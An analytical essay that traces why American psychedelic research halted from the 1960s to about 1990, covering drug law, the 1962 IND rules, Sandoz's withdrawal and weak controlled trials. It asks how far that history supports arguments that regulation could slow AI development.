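# The halt of psychedelic research and what it shows about slowing AI

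## The psychedelic case and the argument drawn from it

LSD and psilocybin are psychedelics, drugs that strongly alter perception and thought. LSD is synthetic, while psilocybin occurs in certain mushrooms. Researchers group them with mescaline and DMT as the classic psychedelics. Psychiatrists gave LSD to growing numbers of patients and volunteers during the 1950s and began to use psilocybin near the end of the decade. The research shrank during the 1960s, stopped in the United States by the mid-1970s, and slowly resumed from about 1990.

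Some people who want to slow AI development count research on recreational drugs among the fields that society held back despite their apparent value. If a promising branch of psychiatry could stall for about fifteen years, perhaps governments could slow AI too. The strength of this argument depends on what stopped, why it stopped, and how closely AI resembles a drug that came from a single Swiss company.

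### The early research

A chemist at that company, Sandoz, first made LSD in 1938. The drug reached the United States in 1949, and psychiatrists there took it up quickly, as the historian Matthew Oram shows in *Prohibited or regulated?* (2016). Sandoz supplied it as an experimental drug, and American law at the time left control of such drugs almost entirely to the manufacturer. A company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified researcher who stated in writing that they had adequate facilities and would direct the work themselves. In the late 1950s Sandoz isolated psilocybin from mushrooms, learned to synthesize it, and made it available to researchers as well.

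Therapists used LSD in two main ways. In psycholytic therapy, a patient took low or medium doses over several sessions to aid psychoanalytic psychotherapy. Researchers reported that the drug broke down patients' defences and brought up repressed memories, and they used it mostly for neuroses. Psychedelic therapy began in Canada in the mid-1950s as a treatment for chronic alcoholism. It centred on one high-dose session within a short course of intensive psychotherapy. The therapist hoped the session would produce something like a mystical experience, strong enough to change the patient's outlook on life and get them sober.

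The Canadian results help explain why hopes ran so high. In the 1950s, researchers there reported that 50% of chronic alcoholics who had resisted other treatment improved, a rate Oram calls unprecedented. LSD's safety record also looked good. When Sandoz filed its paperwork with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1963, it could cite more than 1,000 scientific papers on the drug, and the FDA's Bureau of Medicine took into account that this research had led to no deaths or serious side effects. Later controlled trials were disappointing, so the 50% figure reflects the hopes of around 1960 more than how well the treatment works.

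Trouble outside the clinic began in 1963, when Harvard University fired the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert over concerns that their psychedelic research had turned into heavy informal use by the two men, their colleagues and their students. By the middle of the decade, a youth counterculture had adopted LSD and black-market producers were making it. Congress gave the drug serious attention in three sets of hearings in 1966 alone.

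The laws that came to govern the research arrived over nine years, and the earliest of them had nothing to do with psychedelics:

- October 1962: the Drug Amendments, which Congress passed after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, put clinical research on unapproved drugs under FDA oversight and required proof that a drug works before a company could sell it.
- July 1965: the Drug Abuse Control Amendments banned the manufacture, sale and distribution of LSD outside approved channels, but left possession for personal use alone.
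- October 1968: a further amendment made personal possession a crime.
- October 1970: the Controlled Substances Act put LSD, psilocybin and mescaline in Schedule I, its strictest class, for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.
- 1971: the UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances created an international Schedule I and obliged its parties to ban the drugs in it, except for scientific and very limited medical purposes.

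Some American states outlawed possession before Congress did. Nevada and California both banned possession, manufacture and sale on 30 May 1966, as Woolfe notes in *Psychedelic Research Did Not Stop in the 60s Solely Due to Drug Prohibition* (2024). None of the federal laws prohibited approved research, which makes it harder to attribute the halt simply to a ban.

### How the case reached the AI debate

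The psychedelic case is part of the AI debate largely because of Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued against a view held by many people who feared that AI might kill everyone. They wanted to build a safe version first and had dismissed the idea of slowing down the dangerous kind. She sensed an assumption that slowing a technology would be "a radical and unheard-of move".

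Her reply is mostly empirical. She points out that the world barely pursues any of the technologies it could. She then lists about ten that she guesses have substantial economic value, and where research or uptake looks drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. One medical example is strep A vaccines, for which she writes that the FDA banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The seventh item is "Recreational drug development", which she lists without elaboration.

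Grace concludes from these cases that people make real choices about technology, in the face of economic forces that are "feebler than commonly thought". Some of her evidence comes from technologies that nobody was trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If such a valuable drug could go undeveloped for eleven years, the pull of profit and need can't be irresistible. That seems right, though penicillin differs from LSD in that its development was delayed without anyone holding researchers back.

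She also sets a low bar for what counts as slowing. A general fall in AI funding would qualify, as would a shift of people and money away from the riskiest projects, or a halt to some category of work until researchers could be confident it was safe.

In 2026 she reprinted the list, including the drug item, in an essay against the slogan that nobody can prevent progress. She asks whether people who believe the slogan think that the FDA doesn't slow the pharmaceutical industry, or that the industry is too small and too insulated from financial incentives for us to learn anything about AI from it. Someone might answer that the FDA only holds drug companies to the pace at which they can work safely, and that the slowness is a side effect. She would happily accept that for AI. She also doesn't insist on a full stop, because she thinks slowing AI a lot would generally be enough.

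A similar item, research involving recreational drugs, appears in a list on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. A user who was considering whether to promote policies to slow AI had asked which policies had most damaged progress in some other field, how to measure the damage, and whether the policymakers had intended it. Several people named nuclear power, and others named genetically modified organisms or immigration law. A member of AI Impacts posted the list, which had fifteen candidates, and added that the group had not yet published an investigation of any of them.

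Those candidates belong to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The group wants to learn when such concerns can outweigh large, concrete incentives. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance.

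By October 2023 the group had done this for three technologies: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the key actors, dates, an explanation and a rough estimate of the loss for each. It puts the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for nuclear power in the countries that resisted it, and at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic. "Recreational drug development" appears further down among plausible cases that the group has not investigated, with no actors, dates or estimate.

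The psychedelic episode may not meet the group's own definition, which requires that someone felt the temptation and resisted it. The LSD researchers didn't resist it, since they wanted to carry on. Sandoz gave up the drug in 1966, citing its misuse outside medicine, but it is doubtful that the company was giving up much money by then. A government might count as the actor because it gave up a possible treatment for fear of drug abuse, but that abuse affected its own citizens and was therefore its own problem.

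The wording of item seven on Grace's list is also ambiguous. "Recreational drug development" most naturally means inventing new drugs for people to enjoy. The LessWrong reply refers to research involving recreational drugs, which includes medical studies of substances that people also take for fun, such as studies of LSD therapy. Item seven does not mention such research, so a reader who takes it as a reference to the halt of psychedelic research is making an inference.

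Writers on AI who develop the argument at length use examples other than psychedelics. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials as evidence that current institutions can produce a long pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for bans that governments later reversed completely, to find out whether a technology leaps ahead once a pause ends. Its example is alcohol under American Prohibition.

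*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses drug regulation as an example but doesn't mention psychedelics. The book argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. The page's writers think the FDA kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They cite it anyway to show that people can slow a technology, whether or not regulators have used that power wisely. They conclude that humanity "absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress".

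Very few posts draw a lesson from psychedelics by name. One exchange on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum does, in a question and a two-paragraph answer, though neither mentions AI. The questioner asked how likely American drug law would be to turn out the same way if history were rerun from 1960, and what the answer might teach people who hope to influence regulation for more than a decade. The respondent put the chance at 70%. In the respondent's view, the research stopped because scientists felt the government's hostility and the funding dried up, although the government never prohibited the research.

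Another commenter on the EA Forum used drug policy to argue the other side, that a ban on AI progress is impractical, and listed cocaine and heroin among the things that global bans have failed to stop. Both sides can be right about the facts. LSD was spreading on the street in the same years that it was disappearing from clinics, and a law that does little against a hidden market may still have a large effect on a hospital that needs permits and grants. Either side could fairly be asked whether an AI developer is more like the hidden market or the hospital.

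### The argument written out

None of these writers has set out the argument in full for psychedelics, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. Research with psychedelics in humans looked valuable, and it stopped for decades.
2. Regulation stopped it.
3. AI is similar enough to psychedelic research in the respects that matter.
4. **Thus:** regulation could greatly slow AI.

The history comes from popular writing about the drugs, which usually presents the halt together with its cause. Scientific American's *The Potential of LSD, Heroin, Marijuana and Other Controlled Substances* gives a typical account, in which researchers ran over 1,000 studies, young Americans began to take LSD recreationally, bans followed in the United States and all over the world, and the research came to a halt. *Research, Restricted*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, makes a much stronger claim. It describes a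 worldwide ban on the study of psychedelics and other drugs, and calls it the most extreme censorship of science since the Catholic Church banned the telescope.

Writers who have studied the causes more closely are less sure. Woolfe argues that prohibition was only one of the causes, and Oram argues that the US government never prohibited LSD research. If they are right, the argument above is weak as it stands, because it infers what regulation can do to AI from what regulation did to psychedelics. A looser version would survive. The ways of slowing AI that Grace has in mind include limiting computing power, persuading funders, attaching stigma to risky work, and getting researchers to agree on precautions among themselves. If stigma, a nervous manufacturer and discouraged funders together ended LSD research, people still slowed a field down, and someone in her position could still cite the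 case. It would be much less useful to a legislator who wants to know what a statute will achieve.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is similar enough to psychedelic research, and the people who list the case have said almost nothing to defend that claim. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can say which similarities count without first settling what stopped the research. If it stopped because one company, Sandoz, controlled the supply of LSD, it matters whether any company has similar control over something AI projects need. If the requirement to file with the FDA before testing a drug on people was decisive, it matters whether AI projects face a comparable requirement. Whatever the cause, it also matters whether anyone stood to earn as much from LSD as companies now hope to earn from AI.

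People could also mean very different things by the conclusion. In a weak sense, they might mean only that a technology that appears to have real value can sit nearly untouched for years. A single true case establishes this, even if it hardly resembles AI. It is enough to answer people who think technology advances by a kind of natural law, and Grace is mostly addressing them. She goes somewhat further by calling deliberate slowing "commonplace". But she says she has no strong view on whether anyone should try it with AI, only that the naive first guess should be "probably".

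On a strong reading, the argument is that a halt is likely for AI, or would be easy to bring about. That conclusion requires a close resemblance and some idea of how often attempts at restraint succeed. The lists can't show how often they succeed, because their compilers looked for technologies that somebody had held back. Ten successes in twelve attempts would produce the same list as ten in a thousand.

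Roland Griffiths, a psychopharmacologist at Johns Hopkins University, asked whether anyone could think of another area of science "so dangerous and taboo that all research gets shut down for decades", and called the psychedelic halt unprecedented in modern science. The blogger at Isegoria, who reprinted the remark, replied that other areas definitely came to mind. If Griffiths was right, the halt shows that such things can happen but provides almost no evidence of how often they do. The strong reading at least has a starting point if the blogger was right, because there are then other halts to study.

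## What stopped, what continued and when research resumed

The claim that psychedelic research stopped can refer to four different events, two of which never happened. It can mean that governments banned the research, that researchers began no new studies in people, that they ran no therapy trials, or that they did no research at all, even on animals.

### What the law allowed

American law came closest to banning research in 1970, when Congress created Schedule I. As Oram explains, this amounted to total prohibition with an exemption for science. A doctor who wanted to study LSD still had to satisfy the FDA, and now also had to register with the Attorney General. The Attorney General had to pass each application to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who judged the researcher's qualifications and the merits of the study. On paper, this was a licensing system with narrow grounds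 for refusal. If the Secretary recommended registration, the Attorney General could refuse only applicants who had falsified their application, had a felony conviction involving a controlled substance, or had lost their medical licence.

The UN convention exempted approved research from the ban on psychedelics. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* refers to a "global prohibition in 1971", which fairly describes what happened to recreational use and ordinary treatment but is misleading about research.

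The distinction mattered a lot to the early researchers because much of their work was close to ordinary practice. *A rapid narrative review of the clinical evolution of psychedelic treatment* (Kishon, Modlin and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 studies from the period and marks only five as having a control group. In many of the others, therapists gave patients the drug and recorded how they seemed to be doing.

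### How many researchers were left

Oram dates the start of the field's decline to 1963, though the number of LSD investigators Sandoz sponsored in the United States rose from 17 that year to about 70 by early 1966. The date and the figures can both be right, because Sandoz's 1963 filing with the FDA limited the drug to hospital projects that had government grants or worked under a government agency. The count therefore excluded private doctors who had used LSD for years. The earlier field was probably much larger. University of Calgary's *Researcher explores America's longest running LSD experiment* (2016) estimates that 40,000 people took LSD in tests between 1950 and 1963, though some were soldiers who did not know what they were taking.

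LSD research fell most steeply in April 1966, when Sandoz withdrew its sponsorship and recalled the drug from most of its investigators. After talks with federal agencies, the company let 12 keep their supplies while each filed an IND, the notice that the FDA requires before anyone tests an unapproved drug on people. Nine programmes remained when the FDA's commissioner, James Goddard, appeared before a Senate subcommittee in May. He said that some of the projects that had ended were finishing anyway. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which had been funding about 20 LSD studies in late 1965, took over Sandoz's stock and distributed it.

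The number of programmes fell by almost nine-tenths within weeks, four years before Schedule I existed. But Oram thinks that LSD research in the 1960s "transformed rather than died", because the surviving groups ran larger and more rigorous trials than the many small teams before them. Few of the early studies had controls, so the loss of useful evidence was probably smaller than the loss of researchers.

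### Spring Grove

Psychedelic research continued after the 1970 law at Spring Grove State Hospital in Maryland, where Albert Kurland, Sanford Unger and their colleagues ran a programme from the late 1960s until 1976. The University of Calgary describes it as the largest and most systematic study of psychedelic drugs and psychotherapy attempted up to then. Charles Savage, one of the first Americans to work with LSD, had moved to the hospital in February 1965 from a private foundation in California, which lost its FDA permission the same month.

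The patients had alcoholism, neuroses, narcotic addiction or distress from cancer. Walter Pahnke, a psychiatrist in the group, reported on more than 300 people, and Kishon and colleagues list his work among the few early studies with controls. Doses ranged from 200 to 450 micrograms, enough to produce the single overwhelming session required in psychedelic therapy.

The programme continued for almost six years after Congress put LSD in the same class as heroin, and the NIMH kept funding psychedelic research until 1974. According to *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* (2018), Kurland largely met the requirements that followed the 1962 Drug Amendments, which other investigators often failed to meet.

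One programme could survive even if the field around it was collapsing, and Oram writes that American research had faded to almost nothing in the 1970s before it ended. A team that already had staff, patients and a supply of the drug could carry on under conditions that would discourage a newcomer. Spring Grove's survival therefore shows that Schedule I did not end all research immediately, but it does not show whether the new rules kept other people from starting.

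### What the counts of papers add

Publication counts are a rougher guide, since papers appear well after the research and the totals depend on what the reviewers searched for. The most striking gap is in *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a systematic review of effects that last from a day to a month after someone takes a psychedelic. The reviewers screened 3,973 publications and found 52 that qualified. Seven were published from 1958 to 1971, 45 from 1999 to August 2021, and none in the 27 years between.

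That gap overstates the halt, because some research continued. Spring Grove was treating patients during the first few of those years, and researchers in New Mexico published results from human volunteers in 1994. The reviewers wanted a particular kind of measurement, which few studies in any period supplied.

Broader searches show that publication declined but did not stop. *The Bright Side of Psychedelics* charts papers in the medical database PubMed that match the phrase "psychedelic therapies". The number dips in the early 1970s, when, according to the paper, researchers "partially abandoned" the field. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* also reports decades of suppressed publication, based on a search of another database, Web of Science, for LSD, psilocybin and related terms. These searches can also pick up animal experiments and commentary, so they can't be used to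 date the halt in human studies.

### Work that continued

Laboratory research continued throughout the period. Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist who had worked with LSD since 1951, lost his permission for human studies in 1965 but kept experimenting with animals. In 1984, when hardly anyone was giving these drugs to volunteers, Richard Glennon and colleagues reported that the more tightly a hallucinogen binds to a certain type of serotonin receptor, the smaller the dose a person needs. The result has held up well, and the FDA now calls this class of drugs serotonin-2A agonists, after the receptor.

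Psychedelic research also took place outside the United States. *Ethical and legal issues in psychedelic harm reduction and integration therapy* mentions work in Canada and the Czech Republic during the 1950s and 1960s. Sandoz stopped distributing LSD and psilocybin worldwide in 1966, but a few European therapists kept working with psychedelics. Hanscarl Leuner did so in Göttingen into the 1980s, as did Jan Bastiaans in Leiden, who treated concentration camp survivors. From 1988 to 1993 the Swiss authorities let a small group of psychiatrists treat patients with LSD and with MDMA, a stimulant that also heightens feelings of closeness and trust. The psychiatrists ran no controlled trials, so their work did little to establish whether the therapy was effective.

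Other therapists worked illegally. The best known is Leo Zeff, a psychologist in California who secretly gave psychedelics to clients during the 1970s and 1980s. Myron Stolaroff, who had founded Savage's old foundation, later published a book of interviews with Zeff. Underground therapists preserved much practical knowledge, such as how to prepare someone for a session, but they could hardly publish trials or send data to a regulator.

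### The return

Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, began giving DMT to volunteers in 1990. In his main study, experienced users of hallucinogens received injections of a saline placebo and several different doses of DMT, without knowing in advance which they would get. The larger doses produced brief, intense hallucinations and raised heart rate and blood pressure. By 1995 he had given about 400 doses to some 60 people. He was measuring the drug's effects and treated no illness, so his work ended the halt in human studies but not in therapy trials.

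Trials with patients resumed in the early 2000s. A team at the University of Arizona gave psilocybin to nine people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and published the results in 2006. In 2004, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, began testing psilocybin for pain, anxiety and depression in patients with advanced cancer, according to *The Therapeutic Potential of Psilocybin*.

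Kishon and colleagues date the clinical revival to 2006, when Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published a psilocybin study that attracted interest around the world. This was another study of healthy people, with 36 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen and who all took part in religious or spiritual activities. Each took a high dose of psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, in another, and neither they nor the staff in the room knew which drug was being given. On a questionnaire, 22 of the 36 met the criteria for a complete mystical experience after psilocybin, compared with four after methylphenidate. Two months later, two-thirds of the volunteers rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. Almost a third had felt strong or extreme fear during that session.

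The study showed that researchers could produce such experiences fairly reliably and safely. It gave no evidence that psilocybin treats any illness. Volunteers with spiritual interests may have been especially likely to describe the experience in mystical terms. High doses of psilocybin are also hard to mistake for anything else, which limited how well the study could disguise the drug.

Growth was slow for another decade. *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions* counts 105 psychedelic trials in the American trial registry between 2007 and 2020, and 77.1% of them began in 2017 or later. Trial registrations of all kinds rose at a similar pace, so not all of the increase was specific to psychedelics. *Psilocybin for clinical indications* found 193 studies of psilocybin, more than half of them from 2021 to 2023. But 72 of the 193 were systematic reviews, and only about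 24 were randomized controlled trials, which provide the best evidence.

### The field in late 2026

The FDA has not yet approved a classic psychedelic but could do so in 2027. On 9 November 2026 Compass Pathways, a drug company, completed its application to sell psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression. The application is based on one Phase 2 trial and two Phase 3 trials, which are the large, late-stage studies that come before approval. The three trials had more than 1,000 participants in total.

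*NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that 39% of patients who took two 25 mg doses in the second Phase 3 trial had a clinically meaningful improvement by week six, compared with 25% after a single dose in the first. The company counted a 25% fall in symptom score as clinically meaningful, whereas depression trials usually count a 50% fall as a response. Both percentages are far below the hopes of 1960. They cover only people who took the full dose, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the drug.

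A second application may already be with the FDA. The Usona Institute, a Wisconsin nonprofit, launched a Phase 3 trial of psilocybin in March 2024, according to Parrish's *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (2026). Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported on 2 November that Usona had applied for approval to treat major depression, a broader condition. Usona declined to comment, and the FDA has not confirmed the filing.

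The federal government now promotes this research. The White House's *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 18 April, directed the FDA to give priority vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs. It also directed the agencies to create a way for some patients to obtain the drugs before approval. The FDA awarded vouchers to both psilocybin programmes that month. The FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs* (2026) also lists a public hearing in September and final guidance on trial design.

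The vouchers promised a decision within one or two months of a complete application, compared with 10 to 12 months for a standard review, but they may no longer offer much advantage. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the scheme, though the health department says it continues.

Despite this encouragement, psilocybin remains in Schedule I. Even after approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would have to reschedule the Compass product before anyone could sell it. The executive order directs the Attorney General to begin reviewing such products once they have completed Phase 3, to reduce the delay from rescheduling. Oregon and Australia have already approved supervised use of psychedelics.

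### How long the halt lasted

American trials of psychedelic therapy did stop for decades. For human studies in general, "decades" somewhat overstates the gap, which was probably between 14 and 20 years. The uncertainty is mostly about when the gap began, because new projects had become rare several years before Spring Grove closed.

| Meaning of "the research stopped" | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
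| A legal ban on approved research | Never | – | None, although the ban on use outside research has lasted more than 50 years |
| No new human studies in the United States | Early to mid-1970s | 1990 | About 14 to 20 years |
| No trials of therapy in the United States | 1976 | Early 2000s | About 25 to 28 years |
| No research of any kind | Never | – | None |

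## What caused the halt and what kept it going

People who have studied the halt blame drug law, the rules for testing new medicines, or disappointing results in later trials. These explanations overlap, but they imply that research would have declined at different times, so the dates help a good deal in choosing between them.

### Suppression by drug law

The historian Steven Novak blames the government. He writes that after 1962 Congress kept tightening the rules for experimental drugs until LSD research "virtually ground to a halt", and that in 1966 it cut off nearly all of what remained. In his view, the crackdown began before the scandal over street use, because several researchers in Southern California had used the drug irresponsibly. Rick Doblin, who wrote a Harvard dissertation on the regulation of psychedelics and marijuana, also blames stricter regulation, according to Oram, who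 disagrees with this explanation.

Some of the researchers felt the same way. Myron Stolaroff, whose California foundation lost its permission in February 1965, later recalled, mistakenly, that the FDA's commissioner had stopped all LSD research in the country that year. Sandoz was still sponsoring about 70 investigators in early 1966.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. The first law aimed at LSD, from July 1965, took effect in February 1966 and did not directly restrict researchers working under an IND. By then independent researchers had been losing access to the drug for more than two years. Until 1970, anyone who wanted to study LSD in patients went through the same process as for any other experimental drug.

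Oram (2012) points out in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* that amphetamines caused an outcry similar to the one over LSD in the same years and fell under the same laws, yet kept a legitimate place in medicine. So public alarm and a ban on street use aren't enough to drive a drug out of medicine. LSD was more vulnerable because nobody had ever obtained approval to sell it.

### The IND rule and Harold Abramson

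Oram attributes the halt to the 1962 Drug Amendments, which replaced a loose system of drug research with a formal one whose requirements small independent teams couldn't meet. Harold Abramson's attempt to keep working with LSD shows how this happened.

From February 1963, a sponsor had to file an IND describing the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the animal research, the investigators and the planned study. The sponsor could start the study as soon as it filed, but the FDA could terminate the IND if it found the contents inadequate. Sandoz filed for LSD and psilocybin shortly before the June deadline. The FDA's pharmacologists thought the company's toxicity data were inadequate and suggested that the agency consider stopping the research. Their colleagues in the Bureau of Medicine let it continue because the published literature was so large and reassuring.

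Sandoz at first listed Abramson as an investigator but dropped him when it limited the drug to government-backed hospital projects. He thought the FDA had found him unqualified. Officials told him that the sponsor makes that judgment and that he could become a sponsor himself.

Abramson took a draft form to the FDA in November 1963. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who had held up approval of thalidomide, and a colleague told him that it lacked chemical data, much of which only the manufacturer could supply, and that he should ask Sandoz. Sandoz replied that it would remain the sole sponsor of LSD in the United States and would not give him the data. Abramson then asked whether the data were public, since the FDA already had a copy. The company answered that it had filed them in confidence and that they were "not, I repeat not" in the public domain.

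Abramson forwarded the letters to Kelsey and asked how he could proceed. She had heard that he was an LSD enthusiast, and she sent an inspector to find out whether he was giving people the drug without permission. The inspector visited in June 1964 and concluded that Abramson wasn't. The inspector was rather sympathetic, and assured him that nobody doubted his qualifications and that the delay "was just a matter of law".

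In May 1965 the FDA told Abramson that his filing did not show the study would be reasonably safe. He wanted to use LSD that had come from Sandoz, and the FDA was letting other investigators give Sandoz's LSD to patients. The agency had Sandoz's data in its files but could not refer to them without the company's written authorization. It gave Abramson ten days to fix the problem, and on 23 July it terminated his IND.

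The rule allowed anyone to be a sponsor, but in practice it let the manufacturer veto everyone else's research. Abramson suspected that Sandoz was punishing him for criticizing another of its drugs, but Oram finds little evidence of a grudge and thinks Abramson did not meet the company's criteria.

Those criteria may not have been purely the company's idea. FDA officers told Abramson that the criteria had come out of discussions between Sandoz and the NIMH. Oram also suspects that Sandoz was reacting to the Harvard scandal. If so, the controversy over LSD was already affecting research through the drug's manufacturer in 1963, well before Congress passed any law about it.

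Stolaroff's foundation had the same problem with Sandoz's data, but the FDA had better reasons to refuse it. The foundation's proposed investigators included three engineers with no medical or psychological training. It wanted to give the drugs to people with asthma, colitis and psoriasis, and its new medical director was to supervise the California project from New Jersey. An FDA reviewer recommended termination in October 1963, but Kelsey waited almost 16 months, partly out of respect for the foundation's psychiatrist, Charles Savage. The delay suggests that the FDA was not looking for excuses to end LSD research.

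### Sandoz withdraws

By late 1965 federal officials knew that Sandoz planned to give up LSD because its patent had expired. Jonathan Cole, who ran the NIMH's psychopharmacology centre and saw some evidence that the drug helped patients, called a meeting with the company and the FDA on 7 December. One idea was for the NIMH to find another source of LSD and supply researchers who filed their own INDs. Another was for the FDA to approve the drug for sale under very restrictive labelling. Cole suggested that the NIMH could pay all the costs of any organization willing to act as sponsor, possibly Sandoz itself.

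Sandoz was willing to supply LSD in bulk but was not considering applying for approval. By the end of the meeting, everyone agreed that sponsorship at the NIMH's expense was possible. Four months later, on 8 April 1966, Sandoz ended that possibility by telling the FDA that it was withdrawing its sponsorship immediately. It had made no plans for research to continue. Its American medical director gave the growing misuse of the drugs as the reason, although he was convinced that none of Sandoz's own supply had reached the black market.

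The patent's expiry probably explains why Sandoz wanted to leave. But the company was still discussing an arrangement in December, after the patent had expired, so the public controversy seems a better explanation of why it left so abruptly.

After Sandoz's talks with federal agencies, 12 investigators kept their supplies of LSD. They used it daily, so an interruption would have harmed their projects the most. The NIMH took over LSD from Sandoz and kept it for research, though it could have destroyed it.

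Senator Robert Kennedy still accused the FDA of letting worthwhile research lapse. Its commissioner, James Goddard, replied that the agency's job was to assess proposals and that scientists were responsible for making them. The agencies had no obligation to attempt the rescue and deserve credit for it. But an agency that waited for proposals was unlikely to rebuild a field that had just lost its sponsor and its supplier.

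### What the controlled trials found

The Drug Amendments also required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that a drug works. FDA officials preferred double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who has received the drug, though they conceded that these weren't always possible. The NIMH funded four controlled trials of LSD between 1963 and 1968, all prompted by the Canadian reports of recovery from alcoholism.

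| Lead researcher | LSD treatment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Hollister (72 patients) | 600 micrograms, no psychotherapy | Dextroamphetamine, a stimulant | Better drinking scores at two months, no significant difference at six |
| Keith Ditman | LSD, no psychotherapy | A stimulant or a minor tranquillizer | No more therapeutic experiences than with the other drugs; no data on long-term drinking |
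| Arnold Ludwig (176 patients) | 3 micrograms per kilogram, either alone, with psychotherapy, or with psychotherapy and hypnosis | Quiet reflection without a drug | All groups improved, with no significant differences over 12 months |
| Albert Kurland (135 patients) | 450 micrograms with about 20 hours of psychotherapy | 50 micrograms with the same psychotherapy | 53% against 33% largely recovered from problem drinking at six months; 54% against 47% at 18 months, which was not significant |

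Savage, who had moved to Kurland's team at Spring Grove, argued that Ludwig's group had never tested psychedelic therapy. Their patients had a two-hour interview before the drug session, whereas the Canadian method involved weeks of preparation. Only 8.4% had a mystical experience, which the Canadians considered the purpose of the treatment. Ludwig's group answered that such experiences were not significantly related to recovery in their data. Savage's complaint applies even more strongly to Hollister, who told patients almost nothing about the drug, not even its name.

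Kurland's trial is the fairest of the four because his team used the full method. Its six-month result was statistically significant, but the high-dose group started with some advantages. It had half as many divorces and fewer previous admissions for alcohol problems. The gap between the groups closed between six and 18 months because the low-dose patients improved, not because the high-dose patients got worse. Both groups had received the same psychotherapy.

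Passie and van Elk (2026), in *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, reviewed 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977, including those by Hollister, Ludwig and Kurland. Eight dealt with alcoholism, two with narcotic addiction and one with neurosis. They conclude that psychedelic therapy sometimes helped for a few weeks or months but had no lasting advantage over the comparison treatments. They also think the studies were better designed than their reputation suggests.

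The evidence is less uniform than that conclusion implies. Passie and van Elk's account of Kurland's trial omits the significant difference at six months. In a study of parolees with heroin addiction, 25% of the LSD group were still abstinent after a year, compared with 5% of the control group. Passie and van Elk discount this result because the LSD patients had also lived in a halfway house for several weeks and had twice as many hours with therapists, and that seems fair. Some of the negative studies were poor tests too. In one Canadian trial, staff injected patients with 800 micrograms of LSD without telling them what it would do, and belted them to their beds.

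Still, the neurosis study is hard to dismiss. Savage and his colleagues gave 96 patients a high dose of LSD, a low dose, or ordinary treatment. Soon after treatment, both LSD groups were doing better than the patients given ordinary treatment. From six months onward the groups did not differ significantly, even though the high-dose group had received the most psychotherapy.

The Spring Grove researchers themselves eventually lost faith in the single overwhelming session. In a later grant application, they judged this "somewhat magical one-session model" inadequate. They wanted to combine several drug sessions with longer psychotherapy.

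Oram links the weak results to the 1962 law. He argues that controlled trials suited drugs such as antibiotics, which work the same way no matter who gives them, but were a bad way to test a drug whose value depended on the therapist. Ordinary psychotherapy didn't have to pass controlled trials. He thinks researchers concentrated on trial design and neglected the treatment, which is plausible for Hollister and Ludwig but much less so for Kurland.

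Psychiatrists also probably would not have accepted LSD therapy for long without controlled trials, even if Congress had never required them. Most speakers at a 1956 conference on psychiatric drugs already wanted such trials. The law mattered because it made them a condition of sale. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, had won approval in 1954 on uncontrolled studies alone, and doctors gave it to two million patients within eight months. A company that had sought approval for LSD in the 1950s might have succeeded on similar evidence.

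Most of the disappointing results came after the collapse of April 1966, so they can't explain it. They explain the next stage much better. In 1974 the NIMH reported that LSD had no therapeutic applications, and it stopped funding psychedelic research the same year.

### Why the research didn't come back sooner

Schedule I is a more plausible explanation for why psychedelic research didn't resume than for why it stopped. The category didn't exist until 1970, although Passie and van Elk write as if researchers had needed Schedule I licences from 1962. Once it existed, a researcher needed registration from the Justice Department as well as an Investigational New Drug application (IND).

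Justice Department officials chose LSD's schedule by checking whether the FDA had approved it for sale, not by weighing its safety. They treated an unapproved drug as having no accepted medical use. Sandoz's decision not to apply for approval in 1965 therefore helped determine LSD's legal status five years later. The approval test also made Schedule I hard to leave, because a drug needed approval to get out, approval required trials, and researchers had to run those trials under Schedule I conditions.

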